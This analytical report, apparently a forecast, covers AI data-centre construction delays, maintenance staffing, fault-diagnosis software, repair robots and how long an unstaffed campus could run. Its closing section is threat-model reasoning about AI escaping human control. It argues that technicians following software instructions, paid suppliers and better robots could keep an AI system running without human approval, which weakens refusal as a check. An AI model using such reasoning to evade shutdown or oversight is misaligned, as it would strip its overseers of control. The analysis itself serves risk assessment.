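The images are strong evidence against the full Shackelford campus opening in 2026. The first Abilene building took 16 months from land clearing, and in April construction had not visibly begun on nine of Shackelford's ten buildings. In June Epoch AI, which also uses satellite images, expected the first capacity there around January 2027. But the companies may be judging their progress against a contract that outsiders have not seen. If the late-2026 date applied only to the first building, the delay could be as short as a few weeks.

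An image can show that a building is late but not why. Tom's Hardware reports that construction executives complained of too few electricians and pipefitters, so labour shortages probably contributed. Shortages of power or equipment, or a decision to delay spending, could have caused the same delay. A forecaster can sometimes tell these causes apart. If transformers and chillers stand unused beside finished shells, the site is probably short of workers. If a full workforce has finished the halls but they are not running, the likely problem is power. A cleared plot with no activity suggests that the developer is waiting for permits, money or a customer.

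SynMax found that builders are faster and that many projects are late. Both can be true, because a developer that used to take 24 months and now takes 19 will still be late if it promised 15.

### How much announced capacity gets built

Some sites open late, and many announced projects never start. SynMax counted nearly 600 American projects, totalling more than 30 GW, that were once due to open in 2026. By April it expected about 200 of them, totalling 10 GW, to open that year.

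The research firm Sightline Climate found a similar gap, according to a blog by Archdesk, which sells construction software. About 16 GW across some 140 projects was due for completion in 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction when Sightline did its count. Some of the other projects could have started later in the year, but a large project that started that late had little chance of finishing in 2026.

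Both counts suggest that about a third of the capacity announced for a given year arrives in that year. The long-run share could be higher, since some of the delayed projects will open later. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute is more pessimistic about proposals above 100 MW. It expects half to be built and half of those to reach their planned power, and concludes that only 25 per cent of the planned power will be used. That figure leaves out the power used by sites that are built but fall short of their plans. If those sites reached half of their planned power on average, the total would be 37.5 per cent.

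Planners can therefore reasonably count a third of the announced capacity for projects that exist only on paper. A site that already has crews, a power contract and equipment on order will probably open, but a few months late. Companies also announce a site's final size long before they build it. Meta plans 5 GW of IT power at Hyperion, while Epoch AI counts 1,632 MW, due in 2028.

### Workers drawn from house building

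Data centres can stay close to schedule while other construction slows down. Gene Lantrip's houses in Abilene, for instance, now take two months longer to build. In the example of a city of 130,000, the campus hires 1,000 of the 3,000 local construction workers. If 300 of them would otherwise have built houses, and each house takes 1.5 person-years of on-site work, 200 fewer houses are built there each year, just as the newcomers increase the demand for homes.

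Housing permits in Abilene have nevertheless risen, probably because high rents encouraged builders to start more homes even though each one took longer. Permits are issued before homes are built, so the shortage of workers could still create a backlog of unfinished homes.

The effect on housebuilding across Texas is harder to judge. Housebuilders employ many workers, such as roofers and framers, whom data centres need in smaller numbers. Shortages of electricians and plumbers are the most likely cause of delay, since a house cannot pass inspection until their work is done. A county can track delays by comparing its average time from permit to final inspection with that of counties without a large campus.

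### Local bans and the Texas pause

A town can refuse a rezoning, pass a temporary ban or withhold a tax abatement. The effect on the developer depends on whether it has another site with power and whether the refusal withstands a lawsuit. In Saline Township, where the developer sued and the two sides settled, the refusal delayed the Stargate project by at most about three months.

A state can do more, because a developer cannot avoid its rules by moving to the next county. Axios reported that the governor of Texas froze new data centres in August 2026. A pause on grid approvals mainly affects projects that still need a connection. Campuses that already have their approvals can continue, so such a pause changes little in 2026 or 2027. If a two-year project due to start in late 2026 had to wait six months, it would open in mid-2029 instead of late 2028.

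Developers could respond by moving to other states or by generating all their own power. Moving may cost more than waiting out the pause, since the developer has to find land and negotiate a new connection. Generating power on site requires air permits and equipment that may also be slow to arrive. Many developers will wait if the pause is short, but if it is long, some of the capacity that forecasters expect in Texas in 2029 will be elsewhere or will not have been built.

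Bans can also reduce competition for workers, since fewer new projects in West Texas, for example, would leave more electricians for those already under way. A forecaster should therefore not add a delay for the pause to a separate delay for labour at the same site.

### China and the Gulf

China can add power much faster than the United States. TechRepublic reports that OpenAI told the White House in a submission that China added 429 GW of capacity in 2024, while the United States added 51 GW. Both countries have an advantage over smaller ones. Epoch AI estimates that 30 GW for AI would equal about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90 per cent of Britain's.

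In China, chips seem to be a tighter limit than labour or power. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 242 MW of IT power in July 2026, about a quarter as much as Colossus 2 had then. But it uses Huawei's own Ascend chips, and Epoch AI estimates its computing capacity at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's. Horinger therefore gets less than a third as much computing from each megawatt, a gap that extra electricians or power stations would not close. Epoch AI's coverage is best in the United States, so it may have missed a larger Chinese site.

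The main example in the Gulf is Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI. Work began in about June 2025, and Epoch AI expected the first 200 MW in December 2026, after 18 months. The first building at Abilene, Texas, took 16 months. Gulf states routinely recruit construction workers from abroad, so the size of the local workforce matters less there than in Texas, but on this evidence they have not built faster. One site is too few to be sure. Stargate UAE also depends on American chips and therefore on American export policy.

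### What a delay does to the largest site

If a delay affects every large project equally, the whole growth curve moves to a later date. The size of the largest site on any given day is then:

size with delay = size on trend × 2^(−delay ÷ doubling time)

If the size of the largest site doubles every ten months, a six-month delay leaves it at 2^(−0.6), or 66 per cent, of the size it would have had, and a twelve-month delay leaves it at 44 per cent. The table shows the reduction for other doubling times.

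| Doubling time | Six-month delay | Twelve-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (fast end for power) | 41% smaller | 65% smaller |
| 10 months (best estimate for power) | 34% smaller | 56% smaller |
| 13 months (slow end for power) | 27% smaller | 47% smaller |
| 20 months (including the 2028 projections) | 19% smaller | 34% smaller |
| 7 months (computing capacity) | 45% smaller | 70% smaller |

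A delay at one site matters far less, because another site can be the largest in the meantime. If Colossus 2 had missed its June 2026 expansion, New Carlisle would have remained the largest site at 910 MW, 4 per cent below the 946 MW that Colossus 2 reached. The delay could matter more to the developer that owns the late site, since it may not have access to its rival's computers. Companies can also run a job across several campuses, though Epoch AI says this is still uncommon.

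Recurring delays slow growth more than a single delay does. Suppose a company makes each new site four times as large as the last and opens one every 20 months, which matches the ten-month doubling time. Its largest site grows 64-fold in five years. A single six-month delay cuts that to about 42-fold. If every new site takes six months longer, the doubling time becomes 13 months and growth over the five years falls to about 25-fold.

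Recurring delays are plausible because larger projects tend to need more preparation. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that developers once needed only to rent a modest number of chips, but further growth now requires new data centres and chip factories. Longer lead times also force companies to commit money before they know how well the previous generation of models has worked. A cautious company will expand in stages and wait for results after each one, which slows growth even when labour, power and chips are available.

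At its projected 2,263 MW, Fairwater Wisconsin would be about half the size the trend implies for May 2028, equivalent to the whole trend slipping by ten months. If Fairwater and its rivals opened six months later than projected, the record in May 2028 would probably still be Colossus 2's 1,531 MW, a third of the trend.

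## Judging whether upkeep limits how large a cluster can grow or how long it can run

Unlike a shortage of builders, which delays a new cluster, a shortage of maintenance staff would reduce the computing power of one already running. Operators need more staff and spare parts as their fleets grow, and a campus that lost its staff would start to lose machines within days.

### Staffing 100 gigawatts

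At the pace of 2025, the United States would take about nine years to build 100 GW of data centres. Estimates of the staff needed to run them depend on the ratio used. Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs* reports that Meta expects 1,000 permanent jobs at its Hyperion campus, and that an analysis by Data Centre Geeks found one ongoing job for every $33 million invested in a large, efficient AI data centre.

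| Basis | Staff per 100 MW | Staff for 100 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's figure for Hyperion, at 6 GW | 17 | 17,000 |
| Latitude Media's benchmark | 25–40 | 25,000–40,000 |
| Standard campus | 40 | 40,000 |
| Oracle's promises in Texas | 80–94 | 80,000–94,000 |
| Data Centre Geeks' ratio, at $30 billion per gigawatt | 91 | 91,000 |
| Virginia's existing data centres | 150 | 150,000 |

Building 11 GW a year takes about 88,000 workers at Abilene's rate, excluding power plants. Running 100 GW would take 40,000 people, fewer than half as many, but they would be needed for as long as the data centres operate. Over 20 years, the 400 staff of the standard campus work 8,000 person-years, as much labour as it took to build the campus.

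Hardware refreshes add to this. If each gigawatt needs 520 to 2,100 person-years of refresh work every five years, 100 GW would occupy another 10,000 to 42,000 people on average. But the total is still small for a country with 8 million construction workers. Staff numbers also grow only in proportion to the number of machines, so a larger cluster doesn't need more staff per chip.

The supply of skilled workers is a tighter limit than the total number of workers, especially at remote sites. About 9,000 of the 40,000 workers would be electrical and cooling technicians, but payroll is such a small part of a campus's costs that an operator can outbid other employers for them.

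Money helps less with spare parts. At the standard campus's rate, 100 GW of capacity would need about 670,000 replacement GPUs a year. Manufacturers could supply them from current production, but only while they still make compatible parts. A campus with one spare transformer could lose part of its capacity for years if two failed. A lack of skilled people at remote sites would probably cause trouble first, unless a war or an export ban cut off supplies, in which case spare parts would be the tighter limit.

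### Software that finds and isolates faults

Much of the work of finding a fault no longer needs anyone on site. Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure*, describe a system with four layers at a hyperscale operator:

1. the hardware produces signals such as temperatures and error codes
2. firmware, the low-level software inside each device, collects them
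3. management software diagnoses the fault
4. scheduling software moves work off the machine, starts the repair and later returns the machine to service

The operator of one AI platform logged 72,550 repair tickets in four years. Faults confined to one layer took an average of 5.5 days to resolve, while the 528 that spread across all four layers took 36.5 days, partly because signals between layers can be misinterpreted or repairs in different layers can conflict. Engineers' pre-launch tests had covered only 7 of the 34 fault paths that later appeared in the tickets. These figures need some caution because one count of faults that occurred together is higher than the total number of tickets.

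Google has tested its diagnostic program, *HardwareDx*, in live data centres. It handled 93.9 per cent of cases on Nvidia H100 machines without a manual diagnosis, compared with 83.1 per cent for Google's earlier hand-written rules. On Google's own TPU chips, the share rose from 72.9 to 82.8 per cent.

Average repair time fell by 18.3 per cent on the H100 machines and 16.1 per cent on the TPUs, though a technician still has to carry out each repair. The H100 figure is based on only 225 repairs, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 3 to 33 per cent. On the standard campus, where faults keep about 230 eight-chip servers out of service at any one time, a 16 per cent cut in repair time would put about 37 of them back in use.

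Some faults occur outside the site. At Facebook in 2018, software repaired many network devices and alerted a technician when it couldn't. But when a fibre-optic cable between sites broke, the company that leased it out had to send a crew, according to *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019).

### Robots that handle cables and components

The most detailed public research on repair robots covers transceivers, the plugs that convert electrical signals to light for fibre-optic cables. When a network link fails at Microsoft, a technician first unplugs the transceiver and plugs it back in. If the fault returns, the technician cleans the transceiver and the end of the fibre. The next steps are to replace the transceiver, then the cable, and finally the network card or switch.

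*Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes prototype robots for the first two steps. The cleaning robot inspects eight fibres in under 30 seconds, faster than a trained person, and signals for help if it can't clean them.

*Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments* (Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a robot arm that reseats transceivers. The arm succeeded in 25 of 30 physical attempts, or 83.3 per cent. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from 66 to 93 per cent. The arm got into position to grip the transceiver in 92.6 per cent of 1,000 simulated scenes. Most of the physical failures happened at the edges of the switch, where the cables bunch together. The test used a single row of cables, and many real racks are more crowded.

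Meta has more robots at working sites, but the evidence is second-hand. The table draws on TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* and Assodigitale's *Meta testa robot per automatizzare le attività nei suoi data center* (2026), which summarise other outlets' reporting. Meta has not commented on the individual trials.

| Robot | Task | Trial and success rate | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
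| Microsoft, arm | reseat transceivers | 25 of 30 attempts | laboratory |
| Microsoft, cleaning unit | inspect and clean transceivers and fibres | no rate given | prototype |
| Meta, two robots with two arms each | swap network cables | about a year in Iowa; no rate given | supervised trial |
| Meta, arm on a lift | reseat components | Ohio; no rate given | trial |
| Meta, mechanical finger | press power buttons | no rate given | in use by remote control |
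| Meta, self-driving tug | move racks | no rate given | in use |
| Meta, wheeled scanner | read barcodes, inspect faults | no rate given | in use |

The scanner's camera records only shades of grey, so it cannot tell a green warning light from a red one, and people still have to check some faults. None of these trials involved replacing a drive or a whole server. Assodigitale reports that start-ups are developing robots to replace server parts, and Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure* lists automating everything from rack assembly to decommissioning as a goal.

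Hong and colleagues think many small, specialised robots will work better than humanoids, because human hands are already too big for some of the gaps between cables. Standard parts would also help, since a large operator may use dozens of transceiver designs. In 2024 they judged that a data centre able to maintain itself was "many years away". *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026) still describes cable installation, routing and replacement as work that commonly needs people, although robotics has advanced since 2024.

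One worker estimated that robots could replace 80 per cent of the work, a figure often repeated in reports on Meta's trials. Assodigitale applies it only to some people's workload. If robots did 80 per cent of the work of only the standard campus's 120 server technicians, they would replace 96 of the 400 staff, but some new staff would be needed to look after the robots.

### How long a campus would run with nobody there

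Suppose everyone leaves the standard campus and 3 per cent of its servers fail each month, the rate used earlier to estimate repairs. With no repairs:

share still working = 0.97^months

At a failure rate of 3 per cent a month, 69 per cent of the servers (0.97¹²) still work after a year. The share is 78 per cent at a rate of 2 per cent and 54 per cent at 5 per cent. The actual decline might slow over time, because the weakest machines fail first and software can restore some of the others that fail.

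Large training jobs would be affected much sooner, because they need whole racks. A rack of 72 chips has nine groups of eight, and the chance that all nine still work is 0.97 raised to nine times the number of months. The last column allows for the loss of one group.

| Months without repairs | Groups of eight chips working | Racks with all 72 chips | Racks with at least 64 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
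| 1 | 97% | 76% | 97% |
| 3 | 91% | 44% | 82% |
| 6 | 83% | 19% | 54% |
| 12 | 69% | 4% | 19% |

Software that lets damaged racks keep running with a smaller workload would bring the useful share closer to the first column of percentages. Smaller jobs could also use the chips that still work.

But the computers depend on shared equipment that can fail before they do. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft to create team dedicated to data center automation and robotics* describes an outage at a Microsoft data centre in Australia. A brief dip in the grid voltage tripped the cooling units, and too few staff were on site to restart them. The temperature rose until the automated system shut servers down to protect them, which a few more staff might have prevented.

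Dense AI racks leave even less time to react. If a 1.4-tonne rack made mostly of metal lost all cooling while drawing 100 kW, it would warm by roughly 9°C a minute, and its chips would heat up faster. On the standard campus, each liquid-cooling unit serves about ten racks, so if a pump failed and had no spare, some 750 chips could stop.

Power equipment has similar weak points. If the grid fails, the diesel generators can run for perhaps a day before they use up the fuel in their tanks. A circuit breaker may trip and need inspection before anyone can safely close it again. *How to Integrate Digital Twin and Virtual Reality in Robotics Systems?* (2023) cites an estimate that regular preventive maintenance avoids 30 to 40 per cent of the stoppages that infrastructure hardware causes, but an unstaffed site would not get this maintenance.

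A fault in a central switch, or in the fibre connecting the campus to outside networks, could make the whole campus useless even if every server still had power. Remote staff could reroute traffic if another path existed, but they could not repair the cable.

A rough estimate can combine these risks. The Uptime Institute's survey implies about one outage every five years, even with staff on site. If an unattended building stopped once every two years and nobody could restart it, the first of eight buildings would stop after about three months on average. After a year, about five would still be running, and the campus would have 42 per cent of its servers working (0.61 × 0.69).

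The estimate treats the buildings as independent, so it leaves out a long grid failure, which could shut down all eight within a day. An unattended campus might therefore run for weeks or months at falling capacity, but its owner could not count on it running for even one week.

### Project Natick

To test unattended servers, Microsoft's Project Natick sank a sealed cylinder of them off Scotland's Orkney islands in 2018 and retrieved it two years later. According to ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years*, the cylinder held 12 seawater-cooled racks in a nitrogen atmosphere, which corrodes equipment less than oxygen does.

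According to Microsoft's *Project Natick*, servers under water failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land. The figures in TechRadar's *Goodbye Natick* match this, with 6 of 855 servers failing under water (0.7 per cent) and 8 of 135 on land (5.9 per cent). Earlier reports, including TechRadar's *Microsoft's deep sea experiment just revealed some very shocking server data*, said that eight servers had failed under water. That would make the underwater rate about one-sixth of the rate on land, so these reports may have used the land figure by mistake.

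Ben Cutler, who led the project, thought the absence of people was part of the reason. Hong and colleagues provide some support for this, finding that technicians who move one cable can disturb the links beside it. But the project changed the air, the cooling and the human contact at once, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

These results are weak evidence about AI racks. Natick had about 70 servers in each rack, so each server must have drawn far less power than one with eight GPUs. Even the servers on land failed at only about 0.25 per cent a month, a twelfth of the rate assumed for the AI campus. Losing one server also often stops a large training job, while a cloud service can keep running on the others. Cold seawater surrounded the cylinder at all times, while a campus on land depends on hundreds of pumps and chillers for cooling. Natick also relied on equipment on land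 for its electricity and network connection.

Cutler told Data Center Frontier that he had an economic model of how many server losses would be acceptable on Project Natick. The same reasoning favours repairing AI servers. If 3 per cent failed each month and none were repaired, an average of 16 per cent of the standard campus would be out of action during the first year. That would waste about $800 million of the campus's $5 billion yearly cost, while replacement GPUs and server technicians cost about $215 million. At Natick's underwater failure rate, the first-year waste would be only about $9 million, so doing without repairs could make sense.

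Microsoft has since ended the project. Its head of cloud operations, Noelle Walsh, said it had worked and that the company would use the lessons elsewhere.

### Whether advanced AI would still need people

An AI system that could manage a data centre better than any person would still need someone to change a hose, deliver diesel or build a transformer. This suggests people could stop such a system by refusing to do the work. The evidence on cooling and power supports this, since a campus without staff could fail within hours of a grid fault. Today's robots could not replace the staff who prevent this.

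The best reply is that a system can need human labour without needing human approval. At Google, software already chooses the repair and a technician carries it out. Technicians who follow such instructions, and suppliers who fill paid orders, could keep a system running without knowing what it was doing. Refusing to work would be an effective check only if thousands of people at many companies recognised a problem and stopped together. An owner or government could also order a shutdown, but control would then depend on who could cut the power rather than on the need for repairs.

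Better robots would weaken the dependence further, even if they were far from perfect. If robots could complete 83 per cent of all server repairs, unrepaired failures would fall from 3 to 0.5 per cent a month, and 94 per cent of the servers would still work after a year. That assumption is generous, because Microsoft's robotic arm has only reseated transceivers. The robots would need parts, but five years' supply of replacement GPUs would cost about $1 billion, or 3 per cent of the price of the campus. Keeping the power, the cooling and the robots working would be harder.

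*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centres in space and describes the equipment they could need to run without human staff on site. Automatic machinery would swap computing cartridges, crawling robots would carry parts, and visiting spacecraft would replace large components and whole robots. The site would still depend on factories and rockets on Earth.

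Building a new campus without human labour would be harder than maintaining an existing one. Replacing failed GPUs takes about 6,700 chips a year, while a second campus of the same size needs 370,000 chips, thousands of construction workers and another grid connection. With good robots and a large store of parts, an AI system might keep an existing campus running for years without human help. To build another, it would also need to automate construction and the factories that make chips and transformers, or persuade people to keep doing that work.
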